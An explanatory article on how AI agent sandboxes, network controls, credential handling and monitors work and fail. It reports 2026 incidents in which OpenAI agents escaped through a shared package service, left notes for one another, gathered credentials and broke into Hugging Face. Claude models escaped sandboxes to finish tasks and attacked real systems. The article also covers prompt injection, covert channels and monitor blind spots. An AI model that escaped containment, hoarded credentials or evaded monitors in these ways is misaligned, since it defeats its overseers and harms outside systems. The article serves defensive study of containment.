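# Sandboxing and containment of AI systems: how isolation works, how it fails, and the people who can switch it off

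## What is a sandbox, and why are AI systems put in one?

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. The idea is older than modern AI. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a Java applet, a small program that a web page could run on a visitor's computer. AI developers now use sandboxes for agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser and act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model writes its commands as it goes and nobody reads most of them before they run, so developers treat them much like code from a stranger. Containment is a wider term for everything that keeps an AI system's effects inside intended limits: the sandbox, network rules, monitoring and the people in charge.

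Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that crashes. The model usually runs on servers elsewhere and produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The requested actions run inside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this design in its open-source testing framework. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the framework stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in.

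The agent needs a machine on which to run the program and see the crash. One option is a container, a lightweight sandbox whose programs share the host machine's kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and network connections. Another option is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. A small controlling program called the hypervisor separates the virtual machine from the host. Containers start faster, but a flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host and everything else running on it.

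The repair needs a package, a bundle of code that other people wrote. Fetching it creates egress, which is network traffic leaving the environment. The operator could let the sandbox contact the public package registries. The developer OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 technical report that in its research environment it instead pointed agents to a package service it hosted itself. The agent then requests a web page that documents the package. A proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, can check the address against a list of permitted sites. If the proxy breaks, a system built to fail closed lets nothing through.

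Finally, the agent submits the repaired code to a shared repository, which requires a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right to act). In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the real credential never enters the sandbox, and the agent's side has a limited substitute. A proxy checks the request, for instance that the change is going to the agreed place, and only then attaches the real token, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains.

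### What the boundary has to limit

This example shows two of the limits, on what code can access on the machine and what it can reach over the network. Anthropic argues that neither works alone. Code with unrestricted network access can send out any private key it can read, and code with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and reach the network that way. UK AISI treats the choice of tools as a separate restriction, since a model that cannot execute code can do far less.

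Information can still get through when both limits hold. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The agent's virtual machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outsiders reported that instructions hidden in a file could lead the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The traffic passed because its destination was on the list. Anthropic's engineers, who had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, now think of each entry as permission to use every function that the agent can reach at that address.

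The computer scientist Butler Lampson had described the general problem half a century earlier in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives data to a program that somebody else wrote. Even if the customer bars the program from every other file, it may still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, such a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program.

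One way to confine a program is total isolation, which forbids it to call any other program. Nothing leaks under this rule, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed transitivity instead, a rule that whatever a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well. This rule applies to the coding agent's package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May 2026, agents the company had meant to keep apart used such a service to leave notes for one another. The post is about a break-in by OpenAI's agents two months later at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

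The notes went through what Lampson called a storage channel, a place where one program writes and another reads. He distinguished storage channels from legitimate channels, which are the outputs a program is supposed to produce, and from covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same machine can observe the changes in speed. Some covert channels carry the message in the timing of events rather than the events themselves, as the computer scientist Vitaly Shmatikov points out in lecture slides on Lampson's note from *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

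A suitable code can send information reliably through any effect, however faint, though perhaps very slowly. The full remedy is to make the program's visible behaviour follow a pattern the customer has fixed in advance, which may mean slowing the program down or generating pointless activity. Lampson offered a less demanding alternative, capping the channel's capacity, for customers who can accept some leakage. How much a cap helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under five minutes, while a terabyte of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, would take about 250,000 years.

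For most agents, though, the widest channel out of the sandbox is their legitimate output. An agent may produce thousands of lines of code, which somebody will then run outside the sandbox. Incoming information also matters more than it did in Lampson's setting, because text that an agent reads can change what it does.

### Four threats

Honest mistakes are the simplest thing a boundary has to handle. When UK AISI released its sandboxing tools in August 2025, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as its primary concern. An agent might delete the wrong folder or overload a shared server. Because nobody is trying to get past the boundary, much of this damage can be prevented with modest limits, such as giving the agent a copy of the files instead of the originals, capping its memory, or letting it write but not delete, which Claude Cowork offers as a setting.

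Hostile text is a harder problem because someone outside is trying to use the agent, an attack usually called prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will process. Training reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single attempts against the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

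Sandbox designers therefore have to assume that some hostile text will manipulate the model, and ensure that the attacker gains nothing from it. They need to keep credentials out of the model's reach and block outbound connections to any address where the attacker can collect data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 trials. A classifier, a model that labels inputs, outputs or actions as allowed or not, had little to detect because the instruction came from the user.

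An agent sometimes crosses a limit without any attacker involved, because the limit keeps it from finishing its task. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox for this reason. The company says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Unwritten rules don't stop such an agent, and any boundary has to withstand a long and skilful search for a way around it.

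An AI system escapes a sandbox when it defeats a boundary that was in place. It does not escape if it uses an open path, which is a route that somebody left available, by mistake or on purpose. Both were disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped, while agents in tests of Anthropic's models had found an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open.

The last threat is an agent that has an aim beyond its task and could further it by escaping. This threat requires the strongest boundary, because the agent has reason to use even slow covert channels and to exploit the people who control its access. Good behaviour in tests is also much weaker evidence of safety, since such an agent could gain by behaving well until it had a chance to escape. Researchers disagree about whether any boundary could contain an agent far more capable than the people overseeing it.

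The published record contains no clear case of an AI system with a standing aim to be free. In four incidents involving its own models, Anthropic found recklessness in pursuit of a task, but no goals beyond the task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI, however, reports that some of its agents stopped reasoning about their own assignments and began to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That behaviour grew out of assigned tasks and falls well short of a standing aim to be free, but it suggests that an agent can drift some way from recklessness towards such an aim during an evaluation.

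Much of a sandbox's design does not depend on why an AI system might cause harm. A credential that is never put in the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the system makes a mistake, follows a planted instruction or deliberately tries to leak it.

### Training, deployment and evaluation

Developers use sandboxes at three points in a model's lifecycle. The first is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. OpenAI runs some of this training on isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out actions such as editing a presentation. A gap in the sandbox's boundary is an added risk at this stage, because if an agent gets a better score by going through the gap, training teaches it to look for gaps.

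In deployment, the agent works for customers, often on real files, and the sandbox is partly a convenience. Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands. Inside a sandbox, it can work without asking, and Anthropic says permission requests fell by 84% in its internal use.

The remaining use is capability evaluation, which tests the most a model can do. Testers often remove other safeguards for these evaluations. A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure that blocks, limits, detects or stops unwanted actions. Released models, for example, come with classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks, among other things. A tester who leaves the classifiers on learns how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Developers need to know that to decide how strong the classifiers must be. OpenAI (2026) therefore turns off the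 production classifiers when it estimates the upper limit of its models' hacking ability, and Anthropic calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations. UK AISI went further and gave agents open internet access so that test conditions would resemble those of a capable human attacker, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

Removing the classifiers sacrifices defence in depth, the arrangement of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in detail.

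Cybersecurity evaluations also put unusual strain on the sandbox. Anthropic notes that they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. Repetition alone makes it more likely that an agent will find a gap. If an agent has a chance *p* of finding a gap in one run, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a gap with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found in each run, that is about 63% after a thousand runs and over 99% after five thousand. If agents can leave notes for one another, the risk is greater than the formula implies, because they can all use a gap that one of them finds.

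A single fault or mistake can also defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a package service that many sandboxes share is an obvious place for one to occur. Anthropic has since resumed outside cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, under stricter rules for the environment.

### The operator

An operator is a person or organisation with authority to configure, run, loosen or stop a contained system, and one system may have several. A programmer using Claude Code can allow a connection that the sandbox would otherwise refuse. In a company that uses Claude Cowork, an administrator can decide which folders the agent may open. At UK AISI, senior responsible owners and technical leads decide together, case by case, how much isolation an evaluation needs.

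An operator overrides a safeguard by turning it off, loosening it or bypassing it, whether or not the rules permit this. Switching off classifiers for a capability evaluation is a permitted override. UK AISI's decision to allow internet access was another. The institute had judged that access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

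Every safeguard has someone who can change it, even where the designers have tried to remove that choice. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the boundary for each command, and it can run a command unprotected because a tired user approved it. Anthropic writes that no component in the first version of Claude Cowork could grant an exception. Users still chose which folder to expose. Anthropic later moved the software that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, leaving only code execution inside, because any start-up failure had made the product unusable.

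## How are isolation environments for AI agents built?

Code in a sandbox always shares something with the machine that runs it. In the weakest designs it shares the operating system's kernel, and in the strongest it shares only the processor and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A flaw in any shared component can let the code escape, so engineers compare isolation layers by what they share as well as by how much they slow the code down and how much memory they use.

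### From a restricted process to separate hardware

In the lightest layer, a program runs as an ordinary process, but the kernel blocks its access to certain files, connections and system calls (requests that a program makes to the kernel). Claude Code's sandbox on a user's own computer works this way. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar tool that adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time and does not measurably slow a running database. The paper assumes that the host's kernel is secure and does not address flaws in it. Code that exploits such a flaw bypasses all the restrictions and can take over the whole computer, including the private keys and source code on a developer's laptop.

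A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but it still depends on the host's kernel and on the software that sets the container up. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a 2024 flaw, since patched, in a program that starts many of the world's containers. The flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Containers remain popular because they use few computing resources. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak, and 512 of them took up 5% of one server's memory.

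Containers on one machine can also affect each other even when the software has no flaws. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside up to seven others that made heavy demands on memory. In ordinary containers, the program slowed down as neighbours joined, because they all had to wait for the same parts of the kernel. In small virtual machines, it was unaffected once it had started up. A program could use such slowdowns to send information to another program that measures them, forming the kind of covert channel Lampson described.

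An intermediary kernel reduces a container's contact with the host. gVisor, an open-source system that Anthropic uses to run code on claude.ai, intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, explains in *Isolation Levels* that an attack written for the host's kernel then reaches a different program. Code that exploits a flaw in gVisor still has to get past the restrictions the host places on gVisor.

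Intercepting system calls makes them slower. gVisor (2021) reported about 800 nanoseconds of overhead for an intercepted call, against about 70 for a native one. Pure calculation slows much less, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no overhead for raw memory access. Some of these numbers are out of date. A gVisor developer, replying to *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), wrote that the guide was about six years old and that the current default method of interception performs much better. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports overheads of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20–40% for sequential file reads. These delays hardly slowed the agents, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

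A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the agent a kernel that no other sandbox uses. An agent that takes over this kernel needs a further flaw, in the hypervisor or in the simulated devices, to reach the host. Amazon's Firecracker keeps the number of simulated devices low for this reason. *Nanvix* (2026) compared several layers on one server, using a small web program that returns whatever it receives:

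| | Median time from cold start to first reply | Median round trip once running |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker virtual machine | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a saved state | 69 ms | not given |

Stronger isolation is not always slower. Firecracker took longest to start, but it responded faster than gVisor once running, and restoring a saved state removed most of the startup delay. Wang and Zheng list only about 100 milliseconds for starting Firecracker. The *Nanvix* figure is higher partly because it includes setting up the network and the program. A one-second start matters a great deal if every command gets a new sandbox, but little if an agent works in the same one for an hour.

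Virtual machines also use more memory, because each has its own kernel and the host may reserve more than the machine needs. *ParaCell* (2026) measured this surplus reserved memory while agents worked on software tasks. The surplus averaged 0.4% in the paper's own design and 15.9% in a competing one, so it depends heavily on how the host manages memory.

All these layers rely on the host. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses processor features that prevent even the host's operating system from reading a virtual machine's memory. It pairs each agent's virtual machine with a second one that holds the access rules, credentials and logs. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so every file or network request goes through the second machine. An agent that takes full control of its own machine is therefore still subject to the rules and cannot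 read the credentials or alter the logs. If it also takes over the second machine, the rules and credentials are compromised, but log entries from before the break-in survive.

On a small development board, this design reduced file performance and increased the delay for short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network throughput by 51–70%. The two machines still share a processor and its firmware. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and do not promise to close every timing channel.

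A physically separate computer also removes the shared processor, but nobody else can use that hardware. It is sometimes the only strong option. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can use a GPU, the type of chip that most AI software runs on, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container. If such a task also runs untrusted code, METR recommends dedicated machines or extra precautions such as tighter monitoring.

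### Restricting the network

An agent that is well isolated from its host can still do harm through the network. METR therefore blocks network access by default. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a new sandbox can contact only its own companion services and an internal service that looks up addresses. At the stricter of METR's two levels, whoever configures the evaluation names each permitted site, and the task cannot add others.

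A firewall can enforce such a list by network address, but this is crude because unrelated services may share an address. A proxy can check the site's name and the type of request. METR's proxy normally accepts only requests that retrieve something, so an agent can download a code repository but not upload to it. METR warns that an agent can still send information out in the address of a page it requests. Wang and Zheng's proxy can inspect the details of an encrypted request only if the sandbox accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt it. Otherwise, the proxy can control only the destination.

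The proxy can also have flaws. In the Claude Cowork case, where a user's files could leave through an approved address, Anthropic blamed its custom proxy, while the hypervisor and gVisor had proved reliable. The company concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so requests using an attacker's key are rejected. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took control of the machine might tamper with the proxy.

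An agent can sometimes reach the internet without using the sandbox's network. Several model providers offer web search as a tool that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules do not apply. METR tells evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

Many tasks need packages or web pages from the internet. A package mirror keeps copies of packages on the developer's own network, and a web cache does the same for pages. The developer can fill a mirror in advance and then disconnect it from the internet. An agent that took over this mirror could corrupt packages or pass messages to other agents, but it would still be offline. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand is more convenient, but it needs its own internet connection, and an agent that takes over the mirror gains that connection.

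A helper service of this kind is part of the sandbox's boundary, so any flaw that gives an agent control of the service is also a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's containers had no direct internet access in July 2026, but the agents got out through the package service. Operators have to trace every service that a sandbox can contact and every system that those services can contact, much as Lampson's rule of transitivity required. The tools that an agent calls need the same scrutiny. Docker, whose product runs each coding agent in a microVM, notes that some helper tools run on the host and advises users to treat them as trusted.

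### Credentials, fresh environments and neighbours

METR keeps its model credentials with the trusted program that runs the evaluation, so the sandbox contains neither a key nor the address of the service that accepts it. When an agent needs a credential for its task, *Tracekit Box* (2026), like the web version of Claude Code, gives the agent a substitute and uses a proxy to insert the real value. Tracekit Box's proxy inserts it only for named sites and only in one expected part of the request. The proxy blocks traffic it can read if either value appears anywhere else, and deletes the real value from replies.

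Hiding a credential from the agent prevents theft but not misuse, because the agent can still do whatever the credential permits at the named sites. Operators therefore also need to limit what the credential permits. Claude Cowork gives each session a token with reduced rights, which an operator can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

Destroying the environment after each run removes whatever the agent or an attacker left in it. Anthropic does this after each claude.ai session, and OpenAI's earlier research environment gave each run its own container. The agents' notes remained after those containers were gone because the notes were stored in the package service. Anthropic expects the same problem with memory features and long-lived folders, since a malicious instruction saved there reaches the agent again every time it starts.

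Agents that run in parallel also need to be separated from one another. METR's network rules prevent one run's sandbox from contacting another's, and Docker's sandboxes cannot contact each other directly either. But if two Docker sandboxes share a folder, each can see the other's changes to it. Shared credentials cause a similar problem, because a service that receives the same password from every agent cannot use it to keep their files apart. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July 2026, after discovering that agents had taken control of its package service.

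### One package installation, step by step

An isolation environment could combine the protections METR documents across its configurations with a package mirror that holds only approved copies. If an agent working on a spreadsheet task asked to install a package, the request would first go to the program running the evaluation, outside the sandbox, where a monitor or a person could stop it.

If nobody stops the command, the program passes it to a virtual machine. The installer runs there without special privileges and with fixed limits on memory and processor time. Its system calls go to the virtual machine's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not by itself expose the host.

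The installer then looks up the package site. On METR's most restricted network, the virtual machine has no network card, and the lookup returns a placeholder address. Traffic can leave only through a relay to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks that the site's name is on the approved list and that the request only retrieves data, and it records the request. It then contacts the mirror, adding a credential if the mirror requires one. A request for any other machine on the operator's internal network would fail at the proxy.

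The mirror supplies a fixed version of the package with a verified signature. The signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the package is safe, and installing it may run the publisher's code. That code has the same access as the agent, so the virtual machine and the network rules must contain both. The package's documentation could also contain instructions aimed at the model, which a signature check would not detect.

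When the task ends, the operator copies out only the finished work and then destroys the virtual machine. The work needs to be reviewed before anyone runs it elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of two layers fails once in 1,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in 1,000,000. A developer who does 100,000 runs can expect 0.1 double failures, so there probably won't be any.

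Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both layers at once. The joint rate becomes

0.1 × (1/1,000) + (0.9/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000.

The first term represents double failures from the shared cause, and the second represents those from coincidence. The same 100,000 runs now produce ten double failures instead of 0.1. Almost all of them come from the shared cause, so a third layer with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth to a twentieth would nearly halve the number of double failures.

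These rates are only illustrative. Real failures are not chance events, because an agent that gets past one layer can spend the rest of its run trying to get past the next.

The number of isolation layers is a poor measure of safety because one failure can defeat several of them. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The kernel inside the machine enforces four of them, so an agent with full control of that kernel would defeat all four. The other two are enforced from outside the machine and would survive. Anthropic relies mainly on those two and deliberately keeps the rest simple.

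### What developers and testers have adopted

In August 2026, OpenAI set out a new design that tries to reduce common-cause failures. Its research agents had worked in containers, with separate controls on each container's network access. The company now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines. It restricts their traffic both at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of machines, and adds controls to prevent a compromised sandbox or service from loosening its own network limits. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, except to a service that supplies cached content. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other shared services that these sandboxes can reach.

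The design is meant to leave an agent few or no routes out even if it takes over a sandbox, a service or an entire cluster. How much the second network layer adds depends on how separate it is from the first. If one administrator's account controls both layers, or someone copies the same mistaken rule into each, a single fault can make both fail. The service for cached content also remains part of the boundary. OpenAI described much of this as work in progress and is developing tools that use its own models to test the defences regularly.

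Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and its computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. It asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model. It also asks them to keep keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic recommends first having the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

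UK AISI's sandboxing guidelines help evaluators choose a level of isolation for each test. They cover three things separately: which tools the model gets and whether it can run code, how well the host is protected, and what the sandbox can contact over the network. For example, a virtual machine with open internet access protects its host well but does almost nothing to protect anyone else.

UK AISI supplies sandboxing software for several levels of risk. The simplest option uses containers and suits a first evaluation, another manages larger groups of containers, and a third creates virtual machines for high-risk work. Its *Engineering Playbook*, released in June 2026, keeps the principle of matching containment to risk. This approach relies heavily on the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator who underestimates a model will choose too weak a sandbox.

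UK AISI's testing framework has a mode with no isolation. According to the institute's *Sandboxes* page, this mode is only for evaluations that already run inside another sandbox. METR builds on the same framework but disables this mode, because the agent's commands would run with access to the evaluation program's credentials. METR's platform also does not start an evaluation that requires a hardened sandbox if none is available.

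### Layers that nobody has tested together

An operator choosing or combining layers would want to know which attacks each one stops. Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the security of running coding agents. Five propose ways to isolate an agent, and six propose permission systems, which decide whether it may take a particular action. None of these papers compares the two approaches on the same attacks, so this literature cannot show whether a sandbox and a permission system tend to fail together, which matters most in the arithmetic above.

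Researchers who build defences also make little use of research that measures failures. One study in the survey examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands published by developers and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. No paper on isolation or permissions retested its defence against those bypasses. This omission matters more for permission systems than for virtual machines, which do not depend on recognising dangerous commands.

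Rashidi finds a similar divide between two groups studying essentially the same mistake. One group studies agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. The other studies agents that check a tool's description once and trust it from then on. Neither group cites the other, although checking again right before acting might help with both problems.

Permission systems also have trouble with actions that are allowed but nobody requested. In one set of tests, Claude Code took such actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state the limits of the task, and in none when it did. No paper on permissions in the survey addresses this behaviour. Rashidi cautions that the search was not exhaustive, so other work may fill some of these gaps.

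The last gap is that every enforcement system in the survey relies on people to write correct rules. Rashidi suspects that mistakes in the rules cause at least as much risk as failures to enforce them. When an evaluator at METR approves a site by mistake, everything appears to work, so the error is harder to notice than leaving a necessary site off the approved list, which makes connections fail and may break the task.

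## How are contained systems monitored?

Monitoring lets an operator detect that a boundary has failed, either in time to stop the agent or later, when investigating what it did. Before the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had monitors, but used them mainly on the agents that write code for their own staff and much less on evaluations.

### What an operator can watch

Conventional security tools are good at watching network traffic. On June 27, 2026, one of them alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment, a check of many machines for services that would respond. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Network monitors provide less evidence when an agent uses a connection it is supposed to have. OpenAI's agents were meant to contact the package service, so the notes they left there travelled over a permitted route. High volume can reveal such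 traffic, and OpenAI is adding detectors for it. In early July, however, the alert came only after the agents' activity had made the package service unavailable.

Sensors on the host machine record events such as a program gaining administrator rights. They can detect an agent's effects on the computer even when its commands look harmless, but they don't record what task the agent was given, so legitimate maintenance and a break-in can look alike. Host sensors also detect less under strong isolation, because a virtual machine's own kernel handles most of the events inside it. A sensor inside the virtual machine can record those events, but an agent that takes over the virtual machine can interfere with that sensor.

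An alert on account activity finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in. On July 19, a tool flagged unusual calls made under the package service's roles to the system that manages identities and permissions. Account logs help detect strange uses of a credential, but they show little when an agent uses a valid credential in the normal way. If many agents share one credential, the logs cannot show which of them acted.

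The agent's own actions are more direct evidence, and a transcript records them along with the instructions, the results and the model's written reasoning. But in a long run, a few bad actions can be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary ones. Anthropic reported in an April 2026 risk update that a monitor caught 87% of 20 difficult cases. The rate fell to 32% when testers added long stretches of harmless text before and after each case. Anthropic considers the second test less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times during a transcript. Harmful actions may also look normal in a transcript, for instance if an agent runs the kind of commands its exercise calls for, but against the wrong company.

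Written reasoning, often called chain of thought, can show why an agent is doing something. OpenAI found that models trying to deceive automated graders were highly explicit about it in their reasoning. But models do not write down everything that influences them, and training can make the reasoning less informative. In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning itself in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid this because a model might learn to hide its thinking.

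People can also take the reasoning too literally. In July Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

### Live monitors and offline review

A live monitor checks each action before it runs and can block it, while offline review examines the record afterwards. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the monitoring system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.

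A live monitor must decide quickly, from only what has happened so far, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Offline review can examine the whole run, use a slower and better model, and return to old transcripts with a new question. But it can find problems very late. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and that Anthropic did not notice until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. This is a fair objection to any claim that offline monitoring would soon reveal a serious problem, at least in work that the monitoring did not cover.

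Offline review makes most sense for harm that someone can undo. Anthropic's April update adds an argument from probability. If a misaligned model has many good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with the same probability, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most about 37%. Otherwise it never attacks or attacks at least twice, and a repeat attack gives reviewers another chance to catch it. Anthropic excludes attacks that reduce the need for further ones, such as changing the model's own weights. The argument also depends heavily on the independence assumption, since a model that could tell when nobody was watching would choose to attack then.

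OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents also reviews runs after they happen. IT Brief Australia reports that it covered tens of millions of runs over five months. It produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. That is encouraging, although cases that employees notice are probably easier to detect than those nobody notices. OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions before they run.

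If a model's score drops when a live monitor catches it misbehaving during reinforcement learning, training may teach it to evade the monitor rather than to stop misbehaving. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to reduce this incentive.

Both kinds of monitor can check only the traffic sent to them. In April, one of Anthropic's offline monitors read 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents took actions, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If each exchange is sampled independently, the monitor has about a 2% chance of reading any part of an attack that takes ten exchanges in that other traffic. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

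### Seven runs in 481 million

Reading everything also creates a base-rate problem. When what a monitor looks for is very rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. Anthropic's search for further incidents in 2026 is an extreme example.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. The four incidents took place over seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four of them.

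Let π be the share of transcripts that contain a serious incident, *r* the share of those that a monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. The share of flags that are real is then

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here π is 7 in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, and *f* is about 0.019. If the first stage caught all seven, *r* is 1 and about one flag in 1.3 million (0.00008%) is real. Serious incidents were then about 50 times more common among the flagged transcripts than in the full set, but a person picking flagged transcripts at random would still almost never have found one.

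People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take about 380 full-time reviewers a year, and five minutes is little time to review the runs in question, which each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the first stage could have flagged only about one in 69 million harmless transcripts.

This calculation is a slightly misleading measure of the first stage, which was designed to search broadly for internet access rather than to detect bad behaviour. It also assumes that the true number is seven, but that is only the number Anthropic knows of. The company's first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the fourth incident. The wider search found all four incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it missed nothing. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four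 one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

The best threshold for a flag depends on who or what reviews the flagged transcripts. Suppose that a stricter first stage had flagged 10,000 transcripts and caught five of the seven runs. Catching the other two would require more than nine million extra reviews. That may be worthwhile if a model does the reviewing and uses only computing time, but it is not feasible for a human team. Developers therefore start with a loose filter that takes little compute and reserve human review for the last stage.

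The later stages of monitoring discard real cases as well as false alarms. In April, Anthropic's main offline monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, and a summarising tool passed around 30 cases a week to a researcher. When staff planted five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, four made it through all the stages. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which a model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later filtering dropped them because it concentrated on more catastrophic risks.

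A live monitor needs a stricter threshold because it makes many decisions in each run. If it wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and ends the run each time, it will stop almost one in ten harmless runs of 1,000 actions. At one in 100, it will stop practically all of them. One way to reduce these false alarms is to watch for events that rarely have an innocent explanation. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception. In computer security, a typical example is a fake password that no task requires. A tripwire can't detect an agent that never touches it, but its alerts deserve attention even when real attacks are rare.

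### Anthropic's tests on its own incidents

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied most closely. The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which the company offers only to invited organisations, Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text, and all three had reached real systems.

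The new live monitors for sandbox escapes reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic built them after the incidents to detect this kind of failure, so they should at least catch these cases, and an incident that looks different will be a harder test.

The misuse classifiers on released models would have blocked all three runs. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise, so this is weak evidence about whether they can distinguish a legitimate exercise from one that has gone wrong. When Anthropic scored only the actions, a related version of the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet, and a monitor this sensitive would make the evaluation impossible.

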